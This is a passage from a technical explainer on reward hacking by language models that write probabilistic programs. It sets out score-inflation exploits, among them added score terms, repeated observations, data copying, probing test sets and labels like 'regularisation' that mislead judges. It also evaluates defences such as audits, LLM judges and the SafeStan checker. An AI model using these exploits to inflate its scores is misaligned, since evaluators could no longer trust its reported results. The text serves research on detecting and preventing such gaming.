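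Fitting the model again for every point is slow, so software often fits it once and reweights the posterior samples. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, give the formula. To leave out yᵢ, each of the S posterior samples θₛ gets the weight 1/p(yᵢ | θₛ), and the estimated density of yᵢ given the other data becomes

S / Σₛ [1/p(yᵢ | θₛ)]

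This is a harmonic mean, which worked very badly as an estimator of Z. It is safer here because removing one point usually changes the posterior only slightly, whereas removing all the data turns it back into the prior. Unusual points can still make the estimate unreliable. When the data are heads, heads, tails, the weights for leaving out the tail have the correct average of 4, which gives the right probability of 1/4, but their variance is infinite.

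A common remedy, Pareto smoothing, replaces the largest weights with values from a fitted curve. The curve's shape parameter, k̂, measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) follows the usual guidance that the result is unreliable if about 20% of the points have k̂ above 0.7. Its system generates probabilistic programs and accepts those that pass at least five of seven checks, so a program can fail the k̂ check and still be compared with others on its cross-validated score.

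None of this protects against inflation. If a program multiplies the density of every point by e⁵, all the weights change by the same factor and k̂ stays the same, but the total score rises by 5 nats per point.

When data arrive in order, the evaluator can test a program on later data. Dürr did this with German football results, fitting models to the first 23 matchdays of a season and testing them on the remaining 11. If the writer has to submit the program before the later data exist, the program can't memorise them. To stop the copying program as well, the evaluator has to collect each forecast before revealing the value it predicts. If the evaluator also checks that the probabilities in each forecast sum to 1, it rules out inflation.

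### Using the same test data many times

Held-out data protect the grade only while the program writer knows nothing about them, and every reported score reveals something. Suppose the evaluator holds out a hundred flips and reports each program's log Z on them. The writer submits a program that gives the first flip a 0.9 chance of heads and every other flip a chance of 1/2. This program scores 0.59 nats above the fair coin if the first flip is heads and 1.61 nats below it otherwise. After a hundred such programs, one for each flip, the writer knows all the flips and can hard-code them to score 69.3 nats above the fair coin, with every program in the attack normalised.

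Even without reward hacking, a search that selects models by their test scores leaks the same information, though more slowly. In one of Dürr's experiments, the agent tried eight versions of a model, and the best scored only about 0.5 nats higher in total on the 200 test points than the true distribution that had generated the data. Dürr attributes the difference to mild overfitting of the test set. In another experiment, the agent added a bend to a set of straight lines and kept it because it gained about 0.8 nats on the 75 test points, although the true process had no bend.

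The best of many leave-one-out scores is usually too high, as with noisy estimates of Z. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the excess is about 1.5 standard errors with ten candidates and 2.5 with a hundred. McLatchie and Vehtari use this kind of calculation to estimate the bias and subtract it. They also advise extra care when two models differ by less than about 4 nats, because the usual standard error may then be too small.

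*Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) points out that adding a second level of cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the selected model's score but doesn't stop the search from selecting a poor model.

Dürr suggests cross-validation or changing the test set from time to time. The evaluator can also keep a final test set that it uses only once. The coin-flip training runs avoided the problem because the researchers drew new flips for every prompt, but a scientist with one real dataset can't do that.

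### Comparing simulated data with real data

A posterior predictive check tests whether a fitted model can produce data that look like the real data:

1. Fit the program to the data.
2. Draw values of the unknowns from the posterior and simulate a new dataset from them. Repeat this many times.
3. Compute a summary, such as the average or the largest value, for each simulated dataset and for the real one.
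4. Find the share of simulated datasets whose summary exceeds the real one. A share close to 0 or 1 is a sign of a poor model.

The check is lenient because it uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) give an extreme example in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*. The model is a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean, and the summary is the average. The real data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average does not converge as the sample grows. After fitting, the model's mean is close to the average of the data, so the simulated averages fall evenly on either side of the real one. The share approaches 0.5 whether the data are normal or Cauchy.

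A holdout predictive check fits the model to one part of the data, simulates datasets from it, and computes the share whose average, or other chosen statistic, is larger than that of the held-out part. If the model is right, this share is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a rule that rejects the most extreme 5% of shares rejects a correct model about 5% of the time. With Cauchy data, the averages of the two parts usually differ by much more than a normal model predicts. By Moran and colleagues' formula, with 100 points in each part and a model standard deviation of 1, the check rejects the normal model about 91% of the time.

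The same pattern appeared in a regression with 50 data points and 100 coefficients, which overfitted badly when the priors on the coefficients were very wide. The ordinary check gave a share near 0.5 at every prior width, while the holdout check rejected the models with wide priors. Two published methods for recalibrating the ordinary check didn't help it detect the overfitting.

Splitting the data leaves less for each step, so the check may miss smaller faults, and its result depends on the split. The choice of summary also matters. Moran and colleagues note that the ordinary check can detect the Cauchy data if it uses the largest value instead of the average.

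Predictive checks can be lenient in the same way when the modeller is automated. Li and colleagues give a second language model the data and the means and variances of each program's simulated predictions, and ask it to criticise the program. Because the programs were fitted to those same data, close agreement between the data and the predictions is weak evidence that a program is good.

Adding a constant of 5 to a program's score changes neither its posterior nor its simulated data, so a predictive check can't detect the constant or reward it. This holds even if the check uses the model's own log density as its summary, an option Moran and colleagues mention, because the constant raises that density equally for simulated and real data. If the reward is still log Z and the check only filters out bad models, a good model with the added constant passes and keeps its higher reward. Replacing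 log Z with a score computed from simulated data, such as the CRPS, avoids this.

### Calibration by simulation

Simulation-based calibration needs no real data. The evaluator draws the unknowns from the program's prior, simulates a dataset from them, fits the program to that dataset, and finds where the original values rank among the posterior samples. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. If they aren't, the program's posterior doesn't match its simulator.

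One coin-flip program from training, which had an extra score term labelled "regularisation", would fail this test immediately. PyMC ignores the term when drawing from the prior, so the simulated coins have many different biases. The fit includes the term and always puts p within a few millionths of 0.5, so the p used to simulate the data nearly always ranks first or last.

A program that observes its flips twice would also fail, because its posterior is too narrow. With a large dataset, its 95% intervals would contain the true bias only about 83% of the time. Simulating from it also produces two separate sequences where the evaluator expects one. A program that adds a constant bonus to its score still passes, because the constant cancels out of the posterior.

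An evaluator can't simulate data from some programs. The Stan program that scored 1841.57 has no instructions for generating y, and no probability distribution matches its density, which rises without limit in both directions. PyMC does simulate data from a program with a free score term, but it raises a warning. An evaluator could reject every program that triggers this warning, but would also lose some valid models, such as a hand-written mixture with the right weights.

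### Estimating the total mass

When there are too many possible datasets to run them all, the evaluator can estimate M by importance sampling. It chooses a distribution g over datasets, draws K datasets from g, and computes

M̂ = (1/K) Σₖ Z(yₖ)/g(yₖ)

Dividing by g(yₖ) corrects for the fact that some datasets come up more often than others.

If g makes all sequences of a hundred flips equally likely, the sampled datasets usually miss most of the unknown-bias program's mass. It is better to draw a random bias first and then flip a coin with that bias a hundred times. Every ratio is then exactly 1 for the unknown-bias program. The ratios vary for the fair-coin program, but a thousand datasets still estimate M with a standard error of about 0.07.

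A high estimate is much stronger evidence that a program is faulty than an estimate near 1 is that it is sound. The ratios are never negative, and their average is at most 1 for a normalised program. If the estimates of Z are also unbiased, M̂ reaches 20 at most one time in 20. An estimate near 1 may only mean that the draws missed the faulty part. Suppose a fair-coin program adds 50 nats whenever the first 30 flips match a particular mixed pattern. Its total mass is about 5 trillion, but a thousand random datasets will almost certainly contain no match, so the estimate will be near 1.

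If a bonus depends on a pattern taken from the training data, scoring on held-out data removes the gain, because new flips won't match the pattern. But a bonus that depends on rounding also raises the score on new readings, as the narrow spikes on rounded temperatures do. If a program adds 5 nats to any measurement with exactly one decimal place, continuous random draws will almost never trigger the bonus, so the evaluator should round its test datasets the same way as the real data.

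For a single measurement, quadrature is usually more accurate than random draws. Karwowski and colleagues used Gauss–Hermite quadrature, whose points are placed to suit bell-shaped curves. At 20 points per measurement, integrating over eight measurements at once would take about 26 billion evaluations, so checking one new measurement at a time takes far less computation. Like their reward, this audit is unaffected by a constant that the program adds once.

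The evaluator also has to check more than one value of the predictor x. A Stan program from batch 91 added a term proportional to βx, where β is the slope. For one data point at x = 0, the term is zero and the program gives y an ordinary normal density. At any other x, some slopes make the density grow without limit as y falls.

Testing many values helps, but it doesn't prove that a program is normalised. If 300 randomly chosen values of x all pass, the evaluator can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such values would fail. That may be enough for programs written in good faith. But if training penalises programs that fail the audit, it also favours programs whose faults the audit misses.

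### A language model as judge

A judge that reads the code could spot a constant bonus without computing anything. Karwowski and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge in a separate 12-step training run. It labelled each program as honest, as likelihood hacking, or as gaming the evaluator while keeping a proper density. Of 9,600 programs, 9,203 ran and went to the judge, which labelled 9,198 honest and five likelihood hacking. Programs judged to be hacking received a penalty of 100 nats if the judge's confidence was at least 0.8. Three of the five were penalized, and the other two kept their rewards.

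Nobody worked out the right answer for all 9,203 programs, so the judge's error rates are unknown. The researchers ran the eight-outcome audit on 420 programs from runs with the judge and found no failures. Even if those programs were a random sample, up to about 0.7% of all the programs could still have been non-normalised. In the judged run, that would be about 65 programs, and the judge flagged five.

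In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) measured how well language models detect reward hacking in 517 transcripts of coding sessions, 249 of which contained none. GPT-5.2 did best, with an F1 score, which counts both missed hacks and false alarms, of 45% when it saw one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Finding an extra score term in a ten-line program should be easier than finding a hack in a conversation of about 26 messages, and newer models probably do better at both.

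Two of their findings still matter for judging statistical programs. The models often called a hack harmless when the agent had been open about it, so a reassuring label such as "regularisation" might also mislead a judge. The models also did better when they could compare transcripts, especially if most of the transcripts were honest. GRPO already produces programs in groups, and most of those programs are honest, so letting a judge compare them would take little extra work.

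Even a weak judge can deter hacking if the penalty is large. A program at the +20 cap scores about 22 nats more than an honest one, so with a penalty of 100 nats, such programs score worse on average than honest ones if the judge detects more than 22% of them. For a program that gains only 1 nat, the threshold is 1%, although small gains may be harder to detect. A large penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. If the judge wrongly penalised 1% of honest programs, honest programs would lose 1 nat on average, and if most of the penalised ones were unusual but valid models, training would teach the program writer to avoid such models.

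## Can a modelling language guarantee that every program is normalised?

A modelling language can guarantee this if it is restricted enough. Audits and judges examine programs one at a time and can miss a fault, but a compiler can reject a class of faulty programs before any runs. Karwowski and colleagues define a small modelling language, remove the parts that make likelihood hacking possible, and prove that every program in the remaining *safe fragment* has a total mass of exactly 1.

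### The rules of the safe fragment

The full language can draw random values, observe data and add free score terms. Three rules make it safe:

- A program must use each data point exactly once, in an observe statement.
- It can't contain free score terms.
- It can observe data only against true probability distributions. Adding two densities is therefore forbidden, but a mixture whose weights sum to 1 is fine.

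Together they block all four of the exploits described earlier: added score terms, summed densities, repeated observations and parameters copied from the data.

The language enforces the rule about data points by separating data variables from ordinary variables. Ordinary variables hold predictors, the number of flips, and any unknowns the program has drawn. A program can use them in any calculation. A data variable holds a value that the program is supposed to explain, and it can appear only as the thing being observed, not in arithmetic, in a condition, or among the parameters of a distribution. If `y` is a data variable, `bern(y)` is not a valid distribution, so the program that copies each flip into its own chance of heads doesn't compile.

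An observe statement returns the value it has just scored, and the program can store that value in an ordinary variable. From then on it can use the value freely. Here the second flip tends to repeat the first:

```
a ← observe(y1, bern(0.5))
b ← observe(y2, bern(if a then 0.9 else 0.2))
return(b)
```

The four possible pairs have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, which sum to 1. The program stays normalised when it reuses y1 because it scores y1 before using it to predict y2, and the two probabilities for y2 sum to 1 whatever the value of y1.

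The order of observation matters. Suppose a program predicted each flip from the other, with the same chances of 0.9 and 0.2. The four pairs would get 0.81, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.64, which add up to 1.49 instead of 1. Statisticians sometimes fit models with this kind of product, called a pseudo-likelihood, but it isn't a probability of the data. The safe fragment rejects the program because one of the two flips would have to appear in a calculation before the program had observed it.

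The same rule permits a regression whose predictor x is a noisy measurement. The program observes x first, then uses the returned value to predict y.

A program in the safe fragment consists of five forms, and the compiler checks which data variables each one uses:

| Form | Data variables it must use |
|---|---|
| `return(value)` | None |
| `sample(distribution)` | None |
| `observe(y, distribution)` | y and no others |
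| One step followed by another | Each variable goes to one step only |
| `if` guard `then` A `else` B | The guard uses some, and A and B must each use all the rest |

Because `return` and `sample` accept no data variables, a program can't leave any unused. This rules out the empty model, which ignored the flips and gave every sequence a score of 0.

Calculations can also produce invalid parameters, such as a negative standard deviation or a 1.3 probability of heads. The formal language replaces an invalid standard deviation with 1, and an invalid probability with 0 or 1, whichever is closer. Every distribution in a program is therefore a valid probability distribution, even if the author made a mistake.

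### Branching

A program can choose between two models at random:

```
if sample(bern(0.5))
then observe(y, gauss(0, 1))
else observe(y, gauss(0, 10))
```

Half the time, y comes from a narrow normal distribution, and half the time from a wide one. The result is a proper mixture, with M = ½ + ½ = 1.

Now suppose the program looks at y to decide which model to use:

```
if -2 < y and y < 2
then observe(y, gauss(0, 1))
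else observe(y, gauss(0, 10))
```

The program now uses the narrow distribution for measurements between −2 and 2 and the wide one for the rest. The narrow distribution has 0.954 of its mass inside that range and the wide one has 0.841 outside it, so the total mass M is about 1.80. The extra mass raises the score by 0.59 nats per measurement. The compiler rejects this program because a data variable appears in the condition. If the program had already observed y, it could branch on y to choose a model for later measurements, but it could no longer change the score of y itself.

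Both branches must also use the same data. If a program observed a fair flip half the time and ignored it the other half, heads and tails would each get ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75, for a total of 1.5 instead of 1.

### Why the total mass is always 1

Karwowski and colleagues prove the result by induction on the structure of the program. They show that each simple form has a total mass of 1, and that combining parts with a mass of 1 gives a whole with a mass of 1.

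The simple forms are all normalised. `return` and `sample` statements use no data. A `return` statement has Z = 1, and so does a `sample` statement, because its Z is the total probability of all the values it could draw. For an `observe` statement, Z(y) is a probability density evaluated at y, so it integrates to 1 over all possible y.

When one step follows another, the proof has to change the order of integration. The table shows why for a program that observes two flips of a coin whose bias p is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Each of the first three rows gives the probabilities of the four sequences for one value of p. The bottom row averages these to give the program's actual scores.

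| p | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Average (Z) | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1 |

By definition, M is the sum of the bottom row. Computing it directly means averaging each column over p and then adding up the four results, and it isn't obvious in advance that they will sum to 1. But we get the same total if we add up each row first and then average the rows. Every row sums to 1, because once p is fixed the observe statements use ordinary coin-flip distributions. The average of the rows must then be 1 as well. In symbols, with π(p) for the prior probability of p,

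M = Σ_y Σ_p π(p) P(y | p) = Σ_p π(p) Σ_y P(y | p) = Σ_p π(p) = 1

The general proof works the same way. The later step has a total mass of 1 over its own data for every value the earlier step passes on. Summing over those data first therefore leaves only the earlier step's Z, which sums to 1 over the remaining data.

When the data are measurements, the sums become integrals, and changing the order of two integrals can change the answer. Tonelli's theorem rules this out when the quantities are never negative and neither measure is too large. Scores are never negative, but a program's weight for a particular dataset can be infinite. Karwowski and colleagues therefore use a version of the theorem for measures that consist of countably many finite pieces, and they show that every program in the language defines such a measure.

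For branching, we first sum over the data that the branches use. Each branch sums to 1, so it contributes the weight the guard gave it. The two weights add up to the guard's own Z, which sums to 1 over the guard's data.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers every program the compiler accepts and every value of its ordinary inputs. The compiler can't accept a regression that is normalised at x = 0 but not at x = 1, so nobody has to test different values of x. The proof doesn't depend on who wrote the program or why, so the guarantee holds even when the writer is a language model trained to inflate its score. Because every program is normalised, the one closest to the true distribution has the best expected score on data the writer hasn't seen.

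However, the evaluator has to decide which inputs count as data. Suppose it passes the three flips as data and the number of heads h as an ordinary input. A program can then observe each flip with `bern(h/3)`. For any fixed h this is a proper distribution, so the theorem holds. But h depends on the flips, so the reported scores for the eight possible sequences add up to about 2.9 instead of 1, as they did for the program that set p to the observed fraction of heads. Ordinary inputs must therefore contain nothing that the evaluator computed from the data being scored.

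The guarantee also doesn't ensure that a model is good. A program that models a coin as fair is safe even if the actual coin is heavily biased. A program with the observed flips hard-coded is also safe, since `observe(y1, bern(1))` satisfies all the rules.

Densities can still become infinite at particular values. Consider this safe program:

```
s ← sample(gauss(0, 1))
observe(y, gauss(0, |s|))
```

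When y is 0.001, the program scores 0.80 nats. When y is exactly 0, the score is infinite, because the density at zero grows without limit as s approaches zero. Karwowski and colleagues note that such programs exist in the safe fragment but don't affect the theorem, because the exceptional datasets together have zero measure. In practice, rounded readings are often exactly zero, so the evaluator should score intervals, as with the rounded temperatures.

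The theorem also doesn't cover the estimation and rounding errors described earlier, which can still give a safe program a reward it doesn't deserve.

The formal language is also simpler than real ones. It has no recursion, so a program can't call itself, and it can't pass functions as values. With recursion, a program might never finish, and one that flips a fair coin and runs forever on tails would have a mass of only ½. Recursion would also make it harder to check that a program uses every data point exactly once. Karwowski and colleagues warn that the problem might become undecidable, meaning no algorithm could settle every case. The language allows any ordinary mathematical function of non-data variables, so it can express many models beyond coins and straight lines. Its rules are also simple enough that the researchers built SafeStan by adding them to an existing compiler.

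### Earlier formal work on Stan

Earlier work on the meaning of Stan programs addressed different questions. In *Probabilistic Programming with Densities in SlicStan*, Gorinova, Gordon and Sutton (2018) gave what they believed was the first formal account of the language. They describe a Stan program as an ordinary deterministic program that computes a score for given data and values of the unknowns. To get the posterior, they divide by the normalising constant, Z(y). This works only if Z(y) is finite and above zero, which SlicStan has to assume, as Karwowski and colleagues point out. Even when the assumption holds, M can be wrong, as in the program that adds 5 to its running total.

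SlicStan, the language Gorinova and colleagues designed, also has types that separate data from unknowns, but these types restrict the flow of information in the opposite direction. A data variable can't depend on an unknown, because the compiler has to identify which calculations it can do once before sampling starts. The model can still depend on the data it is scoring, so the line `y ~ normal(y, 0.01)` is well typed. A line that adds 5 to the total is also well typed. *Conditional independence by typing* (2020) describes a later version that splits a program's density into separate factors and still permits free score terms.

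Other researchers have verified the translation of Stan programs. *Compiling Stan to Generative Probabilistic Languages and Extension to Deep Probabilistic Programming* (Baudart, Burroni and colleagues, 2018) shows how to translate any Stan model into a language like Pyro and proves the translation correct. *Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language* (Tassarotti and Tristan, 2023) uses the proof assistant Coq to verify several key stages of a compiler for part of Stan. Such proofs protect users from compiler bugs, but they don't protect an evaluator from the program's author, because if a program adds 5 to its score, a correct translation does too.

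A different kind of compiler does give a guarantee about the score. *A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions* (2017) describes a compiler for programs that only draw random values. It derives the density of a program's output, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked the proof that this density is correct. An author who can write only the simulator therefore cannot write a false score, but the compiler handles only programs whose densities it can derive.

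### Probabilistic circuits

Another way to ensure normalisation is to build every model from normalised parts, using only operations that keep the result normalised. A *probabilistic circuit* starts with simple distributions and combines them by multiplying distributions over different variables or taking weighted averages of distributions over the same variables.

Saad, Rinard and Mansinghka (2020), in *SPPL*, present a modelling language whose programs translate into circuits of this kind. One of their examples models students' grades. A student is equally likely to come from India or the USA. Indian students have a 10% chance of a perfect 10 and otherwise a uniformly random grade between 0 and 10. American students have a 15% chance of a perfect 4 and otherwise a random grade between 0 and 4. The total probability is

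0.5 × (0.10 + 0.90) + 0.5 × (0.15 + 0.85) = 1

The same calculation works for any circuit, because every average has weights that sum to 1 and every product combines separate variables. If a product used the same variable twice, that variable's density would be squared, as when a program observes its data twice. If an average mixed a distribution over a flip with a part that ignored the flip, the total mass would exceed 1, as in the branching example, where it was 1.5. SPPL prevents both faults by requiring that each definition introduce a new variable and that both branches of a conditional define the same variables. Karwowski and colleagues remark that their rules seem analogous to these.

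SPPL leaves no estimation error to exploit, and it has two other advantages for an evaluator. Its programs describe a distribution without receiving the data, which the evaluator supplies only afterwards to compute their probability. SPPL can also compute the exact probability of an interval, which is needed to score rounded measurements.

SPPL can express far fewer models than the safe fragment. A distribution's parameters must be constants or take a finite number of values, so SPPL can't express even a coin with a uniformly random bias. A modeller would have to approximate it, for example with ten equally likely, evenly spaced biases from 0.05 to 0.95. That gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.0838 instead of 0.0833, which is close enough for most purposes. SPPL also can't express neural networks or regression with a continuous prior on the slope. It could solve 14 of the 21 problems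 in a published test set for a more general exact system.

Exact answers can also require a lot of computation. For a model of 100 time steps with hidden states, a straightforward translation would need about 29 quadrillion nodes. Saad and colleagues reduced this to 1,787 by merging repeated parts, but they note that no method can do this for every program.

### Grading by the length of a compressed file

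An evaluator can avoid trusting any reported probability by asking for a compressed file instead. The program writer supplies a decoder, and the score is the length of the file from which the decoder reconstructs the data, with shorter being better. A good probability model can compress data to about −log₂ Z(y) bits, so the file's length measures nearly the same thing as log Z.

File lengths obey a strict limit. Suppose the decoder reads one bit at a time and stops by itself when it has finished, and let ℓ(y) be the number of bits it needs for dataset y. Then

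Σ 2^(−ℓ(y)) ≤ 1

where the sum covers all possible datasets. This is the *Kraft inequality*. To see why it holds, imagine feeding the decoder random bits. The chance that they begin with the file for y is 2^(−ℓ(y)). Since the decoder stops by itself, no file can be the beginning of another, so a random stream can begin with at most one of them. The chances therefore can't add up to more than 1. If we treat 2^(−ℓ(y)) as Z(y), the inequality says that M ≤ 1.

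For three flips of a coin with unknown bias, one possible code uses 2 bits for each of the two sequences whose flips all match, 3 bits for each of two mixed sequences, and 4 bits for each of the other four. Summing 2^(−length) over the eight sequences gives 2/4 + 2/8 + 4/16 = 1. The average file length is 2.83 bits, close to the ideal of 2.79, whereas a fair-coin model always uses 3. The program that copied the observed flips reported a score of 0 for all eight sequences, which corresponds to eight empty files, but a decoder can produce only one sequence from an empty file.

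The requirement that the decoder stop by itself is easy to overlook because a computer's file system records where each file ends. If the evaluator doesn't count that information, the eight sequences can have files of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3 bits, and the sum is 3.125. The evaluator therefore has to count the bits needed to mark the end of each file.

For longer datasets, arithmetic coding turns a series of predictions into a file at most about two bits longer than the ideal. The decoder has to make each prediction before it knows the next value. Decoding would have exposed the hashed caches in Parameter Golf, because they used the correct token to look up a bucket, and the decoder doesn't have that token yet.

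Compression also handles faults that the safe fragment doesn't prevent. If a program's arithmetic overflows, the decoder produces the wrong data or none at all. If its sampler is inaccurate, the predictions get worse and the file usually gets longer, but the inequality still holds. The encoder and decoder must use the same random seeds, or their predictions won't match. Since a file can represent only values with finite precision, a program gains nothing by placing narrow spikes on rounded measurements.

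Scoring a model by the size of the file its decoder needs to reproduce the data doesn't by itself prevent memorisation, because a decoder with the data written into it needs only an empty file. To prevent this, the evaluator can fix the decoder before the data exist, or add the decoder's own length to the score, which acts as a prior over programs. In either case, the decoder must not be able to read the data from anywhere else, such as a copy on the same disk.

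The main drawback is the amount of computation. A model with unknown quantities has to update its posterior after every value, so a hundred measurements take a hundred rounds of inference. An evaluator that normalises predictions one value at a time does similar work and gets almost the same score without writing a file, but it has to hide the next value from the program.

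## How well do the practical checkers work, and what do they forbid?

Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers, SafePyMC for PyMC and SafeStan for Stan, that apply the safe fragment's rules to real languages. In their tests the checkers caught the high-scoring exploits from training, but nearly all of those used a free score term, which is easy to ban. There is much less evidence about subtler faults. SafeStan also rejects about 38% of the published Stan models that the team collected, including some standard ones from ecology and medicine.

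### SafePyMC

A PyMC program is a Python function that builds a model object. SafePyMC inspects this object before inference starts and rejects it if

- it contains a free score term (`pm.Potential`),
- it uses a custom log density (`pm.DensityDist` or `pm.CustomDist`), or
- its observations aren't tied to the data that the evaluator supplied.

The last rule stops a program from ignoring the data or from observing an invented measurement whose density adds to the score. The whole check is fast because it needs no sampling.

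SafePyMC's main weakness is that it checks the model only after the program has run as ordinary Python, and Python code can change almost anything in its own process. For example, a program could replace the function that computes the normal distribution's log density, and the model object would still show an ordinary normal distribution. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that no amount of extra work can make SafePyMC complete.

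Even without tampering, these three rules are weaker than those of the safe fragment. None of them forbids setting p to the observed flip. They also allow this line, which treats coin flips as measurements between 0 and 1:

```
pm.Beta("y", alpha=1, beta=1, observed=data["y"])
```

The Beta(1, 1) density is 1 for either result, so the total mass is 8 and the reward is always 0, as with the copying program. The Beta(½, ½) density is infinite at 0 and 1. The formal language rules out using a Beta density for a flip because it treats flips and real numbers as different types.

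### SafeStan

SafeStan is a prototype built into the Stan compiler, so it can reject a program before any of it runs. The evaluator names the *protected* data, meaning the values that the program has to explain. The main rules are these:

| Part of the program | Rule |
|---|---|
| Protected data | Observe each variable exactly once, as a whole, before any other use |
| Other data | Use freely as predictors or sizes, but never observe |
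| Unknowns | Give each one exactly one prior statement, before any other use |
| Distributions | Use only Stan's built-in ones |
| Loops | No observe statements or priors inside them |
| Branches | Both sides must have identical effects on protected data and priors |
| Score | No `target +=`, no reading of the running total, no `reject()` |

A simple regression passes:

```
beta ~ normal(0, 2);
y ~ normal(beta * x, 1);
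```

If we swap the two lines, SafeStan rejects the program because `beta` now appears before its prior, even though the density is the same. The ordering rule is useful for other programs. Suppose a program contains `a ~ normal(b, 1)` and `b ~ normal(a, 1)`. Each unknown has exactly one prior, but the product of the two densities depends only on a − b, so its integral over all values of a and b is infinite. SafeStan rejects these two lines in either order.

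The rule about loops rejects many harmless programs. A loop might score the same value several times or not at all, and the compiler would have to work out which. A program that observes data points one by one in a loop must be rewritten with a single statement about the whole list, which Stan usually allows.

The listed rules leave two gaps. Stan accepts whole numbers where it expects real ones, so `y ~ beta(1, 1)` appears to be legal for coin flips here too. The rules also don't mention bounds on unknowns. If an unknown σ must be positive and has the prior `normal(0, 1)`, Stan uses the full normal density over only half the line, so the prior's total mass is ½. Unless SafeStan corrects this, the score is 0.69 nats too low. A missing correction for bounds can only lower a score, so it distorts comparisons between legitimate models, but a program writer can't exploit it.

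### Tests on exploits from training

Karwowski and colleagues tested SafePyMC on 20 high-reward exploits from training and one honest model of a biased coin. It rejected all 20 exploits and accepted the honest model. They then ran it on 37,339 working programs from their training runs, and it rejected all 116 with a positive reward.

These are easy tests. The researchers chose the 20 exploits from the highest-scoring programs, and a text search for `pm.Potential` would probably have done as well. The larger test has a similar bias. A coin-flip program that only multiplies probabilities can't get a positive reward, so selecting for positive rewards mostly selects programs with free score terms. The copying program scores exactly 0, so it would not have been among the 116.

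Accepting one honest model is also very weak evidence that a checker rarely raises false alarms, since a checker that wrongly rejected half of all honest programs would still accept one chosen at random half the time. In the two main runs, at least 1,304 programs had a `pm.Potential` and a reward of 0 or less. SafePyMC's first rule rejects all of these too, and some may have been valid models.

The Stan regression exploits aren't a much harder test of SafeStan. All the ones whose code the team printed use `target +=`, so SafeStan's ban on that statement would be enough to stop them. SafeStan would also reject the example in one of the experiment's system prompts, which is an ordinary regression except that its slope has no prior.

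### Using the checkers during training

A checker that works on a fixed list of exploits may still fail once a language model is trained against it. Karwowski and colleagues therefore ran 12 training steps in which a gate based on SafeStan's rules checked 4,800 programs. The model wrote in PyMC, so software first translated each program to Stan.

The researchers discarded the 5.2% of programs (about 250) that failed to translate. Some of these used PyMC features that have no Stan equivalent. Discarding these programs prevents a program writer from using those features to avoid the check, but it also excludes any valid model that relies on them.

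The gate flagged eight of the programs that did translate. Seven matched patterns for added score terms. The patterns missed the eighth, which branched on the data, but the SafeStan compiler caught it.

The compiler caught only one case that the simpler patterns missed, so the run is a weak test of how well the compiler would work against a program writer that had learned to avoid free score terms.

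The best evidence that gates help comes from the eight-outcome audits:

| Runs | Programs audited | Not normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Six without a gate | 961 | 11 |
| Gated by a language model judge | 420 | 0 |
| Gated by SafeStan's rules | 218 | 0 |

If all the audited programs were independent, the difference between 11 of 961 and 0 of 638 would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. For the SafeStan gate alone, that chance is about 10%, so the evidence is weak.

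The programs aren't independent, though. Programs from the same run come from one model as it changes, and many are near copies. It would be safer to count runs, but there are only nine. If the 11 faulty programs all came from two of the six ungated runs, three runs picked at random from the nine would include neither of those two 42% of the time. The researchers also selected which runs to include.

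Hacking had not become common in the ungated runs, so even a real difference would be a drop from about 1% to somewhat less. Hacking also persisted in the gated runs, where both gates still caught a few programs with faulty code. Karwowski and colleagues report that the gates didn't impair learning, but 12 steps is a short time to detect any harm.

### How many existing models would pass?

To estimate what SafeStan costs in expressive power, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 different Stan models from example collections, tutorials and conference talks. They asked a language model to translate each one into SafeStan and to label the result:

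- 315 models (27%) needed no change.
- 406 (35%) needed only mechanical edits, such as reordering lines or replacing a loop.
- 442 (38%) needed a larger change, so the study counts them as incompatible.

The first two groups make up 62% of the models, but this figure depends a good deal on one source. The statistician Michael Betancourt's case studies supply 302 of the models, and 88% of those are compatible. Without his models, the share falls to 53%. The models are also mostly teaching examples, so the share in research papers could be quite different.

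The researchers checked the translations by running the original and translated models and comparing the results. This can catch a bad translation, but it can't catch cases where the language model wrongly gave up, because then there is no translation to run, so the 62% could be too low.

It could also be too high for automated search. In one worked example in the translation prompt, a program computes the average of the data before observing them, which SafeStan forbids. The recommended fix is to pass in a second, unprotected copy of the data under another name. That is harmless in the example because the program never uses the average. But a program given such a copy could set its parameters from it and predict the data perfectly. An evaluator must therefore refuse these copies, and any model that needs one shouldn't count as compatible.

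Baudart and colleagues provide a partial cross-check that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. They counted features in 502 of Stan's official example files:

| Feature | Share of files |
|---|---|
| An unknown with no stated prior | 60.7% |
| A direct addition to the score | 16.3% |
| A distribution placed on an expression, such as a sum | 7.7% |
| Two distributions for the same unknown | 3.9% |

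SafeStan forbids all four. In the later study, 53% of 538 models from the same collection were compatible, but only 15% passed without any edits. More than half can be compatible even though 61% of files lack a prior, because some missing priors are easy to supply. For example, if an unknown lies between 0 and 1, Stan's default is a flat prior on that interval, so adding `uniform(0, 1)` doesn't change the model.

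### From 62% to 79.5%

The language model also gave a main reason for most of the incompatible labels:

| Main obstacle | Models |
|---|---|
| Flat or improper priors | 164 |
| Likelihoods that would need their own built-in distribution | 109 |
| Changes to how the program receives protected data | 50 |
| Custom priors or processes | 43 |
| Mixtures | 40 |
| Other | 36 |

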